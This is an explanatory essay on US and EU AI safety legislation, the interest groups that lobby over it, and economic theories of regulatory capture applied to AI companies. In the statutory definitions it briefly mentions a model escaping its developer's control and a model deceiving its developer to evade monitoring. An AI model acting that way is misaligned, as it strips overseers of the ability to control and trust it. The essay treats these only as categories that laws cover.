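# Interest Groups, Coalitions and Motives in AI Safety Legislation

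## What AI safety laws require and who takes sides

AI safety legislation aims to prevent mass casualties or very large damage from the most capable AI models, whether someone misuses a model or its developer loses control of it. California, New York and Illinois have laws of this kind, the European Union has a broader one, and members of the US Congress have proposed several more. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, lobby over the rules that will bind them, as do their investors and critics. Much of the argument about any bill is about its backers' motives.

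In October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes the company calling its proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The journalist Shakeel Hashim, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), thought the draft read like business interests winning out over safety concerns. One clause would require the government to persuade a federal court before it could stop a dangerous model. Whether people see this as protection against an arbitrary executive or as a shield for the company may depend on whether they trust Anthropic.

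### Four kinds of duty

The American state laws mainly require disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that sets out which catastrophic risks it tests for, when a risk becomes unacceptable, and what it will do then. With each new model, it must also publish a report on its risk assessments. It must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

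Transparency laws hold a company to its own published commitments, and no legislator sets a safety standard for the model itself. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the framework it published. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A company that promises little therefore has little risk of being fined. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes how the most demanding state bills failed and the ones that mirrored existing company practice became law. It helps to explain this pattern that most leading developers were already publishing such frameworks before any law required it.

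In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's account. Illinois requires an audit every year, and Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, reported broad support for the bill in the legislature. Legislators in California and New York put outside-evaluation requirements in their bills but later removed them. Who qualifies as an auditor also matters. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, would have licensed auditors, given them unredacted documents and required large developers to hire one every six months.

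Anthropic's draft bill let evaluators certify themselves. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that they could also take payment from the company they were checking, provided the amount did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected auditors under such a rule to compete by being cheap and undemanding.

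Liability rules make a developer pay for damage after its model causes it, which is meant to make the developer careful beforehand. California's SB 1047, the first American bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models, would have made developers liable when a model caused or "materially enabled" critical harms (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). The state bills that followed dropped the idea, but it has returned in Congress. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The SAFE AI Act, a House draft, would make developers answer for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability is much harder for a company to budget for than an audit, because the costs depend on accidents that have not happened and on how a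 court will interpret them.

Requiring approval before release is the strictest approach. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime under which developers would need permission to release a frontier model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, hold models to federal safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities may grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current proposals. They consider delay its biggest problem because, apart from emergency orders, most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

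These schemes differ in who has to act first. Licensing requires the developer to get approval, while a blocking power requires an official to intervene. Under Anthropic's draft, the official would have to get a blocking order from a judge, who would not have to defer to the department and would have to consider the harm the order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

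### Which companies, and which harms

Nearly all these duties fall on a handful of companies. Legislators usually achieve this with a compute threshold, which applies the law only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The three state laws set it at 10^26. The EU presumes a "systemic risk" at 10^25, a tenth of that, and its regulators can designate smaller models too. Training compute is a useful measure because a company knows the figure before anyone knows what the model can do, but it is a crude proxy for danger. Critics of SB 1047, which combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, warned that more efficient training would soon make a fixed number obsolete.

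Revenue then separates large developers from the rest. In California, the heaviest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, while smaller developers above the compute threshold must still publish model reports and disclose incidents. The Great American AI Act draft added a second threshold of $50 million, below which a company would not count as a frontier developer. This exemption would be more likely to benefit a well-funded lab with little revenue than a small startup, because small startups do not train models at 10^26 operations. Since the draft would also have suspended state laws on model development, such a lab would probably have faced neither the draft's rules for frontier developers nor the state laws.

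Statutes define catastrophe by numbers as well. California's SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come by one of several listed routes:

- expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
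- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user

Other American bills have put the casualty figure as high as 100. California's definition requires a "single incident", so it excludes a run of smaller cyberattacks that together cost $1 billion. The Great American AI Act draft omitted those words and might have covered such a run. But the draft's list of incidents that developers must report left out one that the states include, in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

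The EU's concept of systemic risk is broader and includes large-scale manipulation, rights violations, infrastructure disruption and environmental harm. The American definitions don't cover most of what civil rights groups and unions worry about, such as biased hiring software, workplace surveillance and job losses.

### Preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which overrides any stricter state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The draft Great American AI Act was much narrower than that moratorium. It would have suspended for three years only state laws that "specifically" regulate the development of an AI model, and left in place general laws and rules on how companies offer or use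 AI.

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were the obvious targets. For other laws, the line between regulating use and regulating development is less clear. A state rule on how a company presents a chatbot to the public concerns use, but a court might call it a rule on development if complying means retraining the model before release.

By December 2026, none of the three leading frontier bills proposed to displace stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Sara Jacobs, the Democratic co-sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican partner, Celeste Maloy, stressed that it left Utah room to set its own safeguards.

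### The main measures

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. In July they turned its frontier provisions into a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan has since revised that bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* confirmed in December that the discussion draft never became a bill. Bills that have not passed when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to introduce them again.

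| Measure | Date | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | In force; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | February 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown capability, liability for critical harms | Dead; Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | September 2025 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Law, in force since January 2026 |
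| RAISE Act (New York) | December 2025 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Law, with effect from January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | July 2026 | Publish a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit | Law |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Safety framework and licensed audits; three-year preemption | Discussion draft, never introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026, later revised | Independent audits and incident reports; in the revision, a federal power to block models | Not passed; the revised version has no Republican lead |
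| MONITOR Act | Week of 30 November 2026 | Government approval before release | Introduced in the Senate, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline 19 November, text 2 December 2026 | Government testing, binding safety standards, liability | Discussion draft |

### The groups

When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, he said that Congress had not acted because many of its members "are captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Those interests do not all favor the same policies.

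Frontier developers generally say they want regulation, preferably one national set of rules, but they disagree about particular bills. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023 but opposed SB 1047 in 2024, as did Google and Meta. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building a competing model, supported the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control of the future, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that governments would need to define the limits of safe development in law during 2027. Politicians react to such statements differently. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, "I’m glad that the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation." Jacobs, presenting her own bill, stressed that no industry gets to police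 itself.

Venture investors have opposed AI safety laws more consistently. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, both fought SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. It presents this as a defense of "little tech" against rules that only large companies can afford. The laws affect startups differently. A startup that builds its product on another developer's model doesn't reach any law's compute threshold, but it may worry that liability will make developers stop sharing their models.

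TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce are trade associations, which lobby for many companies. All three opposed SB 1047, and the technology associations argue that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies without making anyone safer. A member may disagree with its association's position, so an association's letter against a bill is weak evidence of what any one company thinks.

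Safety advocates campaign for binding rules against catastrophic risk. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, and the Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Much of the movement's money has come from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finance, and from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, which makes it easy for opponents to question the movement's motives.

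Some of the angriest objections to Anthropic's draft came from safety advocates. Calvin said the text made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the draft's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised a revision. Advocates also disagree about what to accept. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group rejected the Great American AI Act draft as too weak on the day it appeared. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent auditing of AI, instead set a condition for preemption, which is that the federal regime replacing state laws must at least be able to evolve.

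Consumer, labor and civil rights groups join the fight over these bills because of preemption. Public Citizen, a consumer organization, and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, want states to stay free to protect the public and workers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) listed unions and consumer advocates among the opponents of the Great American AI Act draft, even though the draft would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights presses for safeguards against discrimination in hiring, housing and credit. Catastrophic risk is seldom these groups' first concern, but they sometimes ally with safety advocates, as when the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047.

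Libertarian think tanks such as the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University would rather apply existing law to actual harms than regulate models in advance. They differ on disclosure. In a 2024 *Time* magazine article, Dean Ball, then at Mercatus, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed transparency requirements for frontier developers.

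Populist conservatives distrust the AI companies. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri warn of threats to workers, children and human control. In 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed federal testing of advanced models before release. The populists disagree about state laws with the Trump administration, which ordered a litigation task force in December 2025 to challenge them, and to some extent with one another. Bannon has campaigned against federal preemption of state laws, while Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to strip the 2025 moratorium, has since drafted her own national framework.

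## Why companies support or oppose safety rules

A company can want a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Economists developed this idea and several related ones between 1965 and 1983. People on every side of the AI debate now use these ideas, often to accuse others.

### Why a few companies organize better than the public

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to advance it, contrary to the common assumption. Suppose a law would make a million people slightly safer. Each of them benefits whether or not they campaigned for it, and one person's help hardly changes the outcome. Self-interested people therefore leave the work to others, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Olson concluded that a large group will act only if someone compels its members to contribute,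 as unions with compulsory membership do, or offers them a separate benefit for contributing.

In a small group, one member may gain enough from lobbying to pay for much of it alone. Olson expected such groups to lobby, though less than would be best for the group as a whole, and their largest members to pay more than their share. Frontier developers fit this description well because there are so few of them, whereas each startup can wait for the others to pay. A venture capital firm with stakes in many startups partly solves that problem because it gains from all of them, which may help explain why investors have been so prominent in defending "little tech".

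Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses Olson's theory to argue that the largest technology companies will shape the rules meant to restrain them, because the public's interest is too thinly spread to compete. Safety advocates are an awkward case for this argument because they campaign for protection that nearly everyone would share, the kind of benefit Olson thought large groups would fail to secure. But Olson also wrote that his theory was "not particularly useful" for studying philanthropic and religious organizations. A few rich donors can pay for a campaign without anyone organizing the public, though the donors then decide which public interests to fund.

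### Rules that an industry wants

The University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry may seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler thought limits on new competitors were often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then take a share of it. At the time, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, had not let in a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

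Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, the roads were good, and the average rail journey was long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. Concern for the roads cannot explain why Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

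Stigler's other test, on why states license some occupations earlier than others, gave weaker results, which he admitted were "not robust". Fifty years later, a critic in ProMarket wrote that he "overclaims" in writing "as a rule". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although it is now the usual name for his idea. In the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes, a rule can improve health or safety and still favor large firms. For example, an established company can prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective much more easily than a small innovator can.

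Bruce Yandle added moral campaigners to this account. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed regulations, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and were sometimes afraid that he would get rid of the rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this using the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained a day without legal competition. The two groups did not have to like each other or make a deal. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers had money to protect them.

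Yandle thought that regulators also had interests, and preferred simple, uniform rules because these are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. A compute threshold is a rule of this kind. These interests don't determine whether a rule is good. Closing bars on Sunday, for example, may have reduced violence even though bootleggers profited from it.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm can profit from a burden it shares with its competitors. They compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out a smaller one and hopes to recover its losses later. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, and it works even if the rival survives. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless" to the firm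 that wants it.

Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals that accept the market price. Suppose that a rule raises the rivals' marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. They produce less, and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. For small changes, the model gives:

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + D ÷ (s × S))

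Here D measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, S measures how strongly rivals increase their output in response, and s is the rivals' combined market share. Suppose D is 1, S is 2 and s is one half. If a rule adds $1.00 to the rivals' marginal cost and 10 cents to the dominant firm's average cost, the price rises by 50 cents and the dominant firm makes 40 cents more on each unit. If customers were nine times as sensitive to price, the price would rise by only 10 cents and the gain would disappear.

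AI transparency laws fit this model badly. Writing a safety framework costs about the same however much a company sells, so it raises fixed costs but not marginal cost. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost normally helps the leading firm only if it pushes some rivals out of the market or deters others from entering, so its size relative to a rival's revenue is crucial.

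### What a revenue exemption changes

Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year. The table compares a law that covers all developers with one that exempts companies earning less than $500 million. The $500 million threshold is California's, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with the exemption |
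|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0 |
| $499 million | 0.4% | 0 |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, the $20 million startup would pay 500 times as large a share of its revenue to comply with the rule as the $10 billion developer would. That cost could easily put the startup out of business. With the exemption, the company just above the threshold bears the heaviest burden, paying 20 times the share that the largest developer pays.

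A company just below the line also has a reason to stay there. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs about $10 million in additional sales to cover the $2 million compliance cost, which is a minor nuisance for a company growing quickly. A cost of 0.4% of revenue is also unlikely to drive anyone out of the market, so the largest developer gains very little from the law. If compliance cost $100 million, the company at the line would pay 20% of its revenue and the largest developer 1%, which might give a leading developer a strong reason to favor the rule. Arguments about capture therefore depend on the cost of compliance, which the participants seldom estimate.

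Stigler expected something like this exemption. He argued that small firms have more political influence than their market share would give them, and cited the oil import quotas of 1959. The government gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest 3.8%.

Licensing delays and liability affect companies differently from the $2 million cost. A license that delays a release for months might do the most harm to a company that is short of cash and has only one product. Liability for damage tends to grow with the number of people using a model, so it may be greatest for the market leader.

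### Altman's request and Andreessen's reply

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked him what rules he would make. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, Altman proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported that he also wanted companies to test models before releasing them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar case for licensing, which he compared to a driving test.

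The following month, the investor Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay applying Yandle's theory to AI. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and companies that would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. He developed the argument on a podcast, saying that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*). He said a company would need "fleets of lawyers" and a staff of former officials to compete. Andreessen thought the lobbying was also aimed at open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He did not name the companies, and his firm declined to do so when asked.

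Yandle's theory applies to Andreessen as well. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, and in 2023 he sat on the board of Meta, which releases models for others to download. He had a financial reason to oppose licensing, just as Altman may have had one to favor it. Anyone who dismisses Altman's proposal because of a possible financial motive would have to dismiss Andreessen's objection too.

In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle allowed that Altman's appeal might be altruistic and asked "who can know?" He was more confident that a company that helps write the standards for everyone gets a head start on meeting them. The license Altman proposed would have applied only above a certain scale, so it would probably have spared most startups. It would more likely have hurt well-funded developers about to reach that scale. For them, a license comes much closer than any transparency law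 to the control of entry that Stigler described.

### Predictions and positions

If leading developers want strict rules to burden their rivals, they should support a demanding bill, especially one that requires what they already do. New challengers should oppose it. Companies that release downloadable models should also oppose it, because they cannot shut down copies that other people hold, and so should investors whose startups depend on those models. The next table compares these predictions with the positions that companies took after Altman's testimony, mainly on California's SB 1047.

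| Company | Prediction for a strict bill | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Support, as a leader | Asked for licensing in 2023; opposed SB 1047 |
| Google | Support, as a leader | Called for AI regulation; opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Oppose, because it released downloadable models | Opposed SB 1047 |
| xAI | Oppose, as a new challenger | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported SB 1047 |
| Anthropic | Unclear, as a challenger that already had a safety framework | Warned against overly prescriptive rules in SB 1047; endorsed SB 53 in 2025 |
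| Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose, as an investor in startups | Opposed SB 1047 |

The predictions hold for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz and fail for OpenAI, Google and xAI. Six cases are too few to refute a theory, and SB 1047 is an imperfect test because it combined paperwork with liability. OpenAI and Google had many users and a lot of money for plaintiffs to pursue, so they had selfish reasons to oppose the bill. But that explanation contradicts the claim that the two companies wanted a strict law to hold back their competitors.

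If support for a bill shows that a company wants to crush its rivals, and opposition shows that it wants to avoid responsibility, then no position could count as evidence of good faith. Stronger evidence that a leading developer wants to hurt competitors would be a request that legislators remove an exemption for smaller companies, or require everyone to follow an expensive procedure that the developer had already paid for.

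Critics of AI regulation have continued to warn of regulatory capture even after the predictions failed. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024), an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, welcomed the veto of SB 1047 on behalf of advocates of "common-sense AI regulation" and warned that excessive regulation could enable capture. He wanted new rules only for "marginal risk", meaning dangers that AI adds to those of existing computer systems. His position is reasonable to debate, but two of the biggest potential beneficiaries of capture had also opposed the bill.

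### Too strict for rivals, or too weak for anyone

Regulatory capture can take two forms that need opposite remedies. Andreessen worries that large companies will obtain rules so demanding that smaller ones cannot compete, which would call for lighter regulation or better exemptions. Companies can also weaken a rule until none of them has to change much, which would call for a stricter rule.

The record so far fits the weak form better. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts mainly feared absent or weak regulation, or regulation that favored some policy goals too heavily. This is expert opinion, but the companies' conduct is consistent with it. The forum post *Reverse Regulatory Capture* recounts how OpenAI lobbied the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" class, which carries strict legal duties.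 *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of its AI Act. The final law exempts free and open-source systems, with exceptions such as high-risk uses.

In California, the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. The AI Now Institute argued in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that this was a narrow bill that sought basic documentation and review from the largest companies, and that much of the industry fought it after welcoming regulation in general. The laws that did pass in 2025 mostly copied the leading developers' existing practices.

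But a weak law is a captured law only if the public interest required a stronger one. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk is remote can see the same amendments as legislators' response to good objections. The strict form of capture has also had little chance to appear, because no American government has licensed frontier models. The MONITOR Act would license them, which would make Stigler's airline example much more relevant than it is to a duty to publish a document.

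### The case that safety rules invite capture

Metcalf (2025), writing for the libertarian R Street Institute, gives a fuller and fairer argument than Andreessen's. He accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and does not accuse them of trying to capture regulators. Companies may share their worries. But he thinks the result can be the same as if the industry had lobbied for favorable laws directly.

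Metcalf's case begins with competition. Leadership at the frontier had passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and the price of a given quality of AI had fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. This benefits customers but hurts the leaders, who might look to government for relief. They are well placed to get it, because legislators rely on the industry's expertise to understand the technology and the big companies already have lobbyists. Entrepreneurs who have not yet started a company have no one to represent them. Public fear also makes it politically easier to help the leaders, because a self-serving rule can pass as a precaution. Metcalf cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while only 25% said the same of its benefits.

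Metcalf's argument explains well why a leading developer might want a burdensome rule, but it is less convincing on whether companies have obtained such rules. The small firms in the argument mostly fall below the thresholds in the American transparency laws, and two of the leading developers with the most to gain from SB 1047 tried to stop it. A rule's effect on competition also depends on how legislators write it. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses a mathematical model of incentives to study companies that build general models and those that adapt them for particular uses. It finds that badly designed minimum requirements can make AI less safe, because the original developer leaves safety work to the companies downstream, but that better-designed ones can improve safety and leave both kinds of company better off. No one has yet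 tested this result on an actual law, but it shows that a safety rule need not benefit large firms at the expense of small ones.

Metcalf would rely on private governance instead, with competing organizations setting standards and insurers and rating agencies judging how safe a model is. Those that gave careless assurances would lose customers. Credit-rating agencies, which he mentions, are a poor example because banks paid them to rate the banks' own bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Yew and Judge use this history to warn about AI evaluators that depend on the companies they assess. Replacing a regulator with a paid evaluator doesn't remove the risk of capture, and it may make the captured party harder for voters to dismiss.

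### The case that safety practices keep the law away

Yew and Judge suspect the companies of doing the opposite. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 distinguished two ways a company can reduce a law's burden. It can design its technology so that an existing law doesn't apply, or it can influence the law itself. Wu had lobbying in mind for the second, but Yew and Judge argue that safety work can serve the same purpose. They compare it to backburning, in which firefighters set a controlled fire to stop a wild one.

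Yew and Judge's best example is the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. The promises in developers' voluntary frameworks depend on reliable tests of what a model can do, and companies have described those tests as rigorous science. Yet when governments considered binding rules, the same companies emphasized how immature the science was. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that risk evaluation was "nascent" and that officials should help develop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same point about SB 1047 in 2024, calling it a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The companies' research funding then helps establish evaluation as the proper way to govern AI. Yew and Judge also note that when Anthropic introduced its framework in 2023, it reassured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or make its products less available.

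The companies have a reasonable answer to the charge of inconsistency, which is that a test may be good enough for a policy that a developer can revise next month but too crude for a statute that might stand for ten years. Yew and Judge's argument concerns how safety practices affect regulation, and it would hold even if every engineer involved meant well. They do not claim that the practices fail to protect anyone or that the companies are necessarily insincere.

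Three states then made the frameworks compulsory, which is harder to reconcile with Yew and Judge's account. If voluntary frameworks served mainly to prevent legislation, they failed. A legislature can more easily require something the largest companies already do, because those companies can hardly call it impossible. But the companies did write the first version of what became the law. Yew and Judge seem to be right that voluntary safety work shaped regulation, but wrong so far to expect it to replace regulation.

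## How lobbying reaches the text of a rule

Companies set an example with their own safety frameworks, but they also try to influence rules directly, as do advocacy groups. Both have at least six channels for this, some of which leave a much better public record than others.

| Channel | What goes in | What can come out | Public trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Speeches, private dinners, voluntary commitments | The problems and remedies that legislators consider | Hearing transcripts; little from private events |
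| Technical information | Briefings, test results, written comments | Definitions, thresholds, views of what is feasible | Comments are public; most briefings are not |
| Draft language | Proposed clauses and amendments | Words in the rule | Matching text, if the proposal becomes public |
| Trade associations | Dues and members' positions | An apparent industry consensus | Letters and lobbying reports in the association's name |
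| Former officials | Salaries and fees | Access, and knowledge of how an office works | Job announcements and lobbying registrations |
| Research funding | Grants, computing power, academic posts | Studies and experts that policymakers rely on | Funding statements, where researchers publish them |

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues gave experts a list of possible channels of industry influence in early 2024 and asked which mattered most in AI policy. The experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews and advocacy, which includes private meetings and social events, in 13. Influence over academic research came up in 10 and companies' control of information in 9. The media and the high status of AI executives came up in 7 each. These figures measure how many experts shared a concern, not how much a channel changed any rule. The researchers also interviewed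 nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Even so, most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

### Setting the agenda

According to the experts in Wei and colleagues' study, companies told policymakers that regulation could make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. Companies also urged governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models. One AI ethics researcher thought that attention to generated text and images helped companies avoid questions about military and police uses. If this kind of persuasion works well enough, nobody proposes a bill that companies oppose, so researchers have no draft to study.

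Public transcripts of congressional hearings provide some evidence. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her list of witnesses supports a weaker claim. She classes eight of the 21 simply as tech industry and five more as partly or formerly so, including prominent critics of the industry such as Gary Marcus and Margaret Mitchell. The other eight were academics, media representatives and a state official. No union or civil rights organization is on the list.

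Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and the success of American AI companies serves the national interest. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but that OpenAI's systems could not yet do so. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's caveat.

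But shared language does not show who influenced whom. Leach pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle with a similar remark by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Blumenthal also agreed with the industry that a pause in AI development was unlikely, yet he later joined Hawley in proposing federal tests for advanced models.

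### Supplying technical information

Policymakers often want lobbyists' help. In Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said that demand for education about AI had "shot through the roof". ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* described lobbyists briefing legislators and their staff with slides and papers. These briefings can be accurate and still favor the company that gives them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than Congress and can produce more statistics. Companies can also withhold information, such as what data they used to train a model.

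Written comments to federal agencies are easier to study than private briefings because agencies usually publish them in a file called a docket. Anyone can comment when an agency proposes a regulation or asks for information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-funded participants submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else.

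Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 AI dockets from 10 federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and analyzed the 2,664 that remained after removing very short ones and copies from mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract citations, then compared different kinds of commenters, controlling for comment length.

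Businesses cited less evidence in their comments than any other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a university comment of the same length had nearly ten. Civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate businesses did.

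This counts against the idea that companies capture AI regulators by overwhelming them with evidence in public comments. But companies could instead be withholding information, which would also produce comments with few citations. Citations are also a rough measure of evidence, because a company can describe its own test results without citing anything. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed any rules, since many of the dockets had not led to a regulation. Their data also do not cover private meetings or whether officials hoped for jobs in the industry.

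Of 779 commenters, 38 organizations produced 55% of all citations to commenters' own work. The 38 comprised 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations, so the risk of a few participants filling the record with their own research is not specific to industry.

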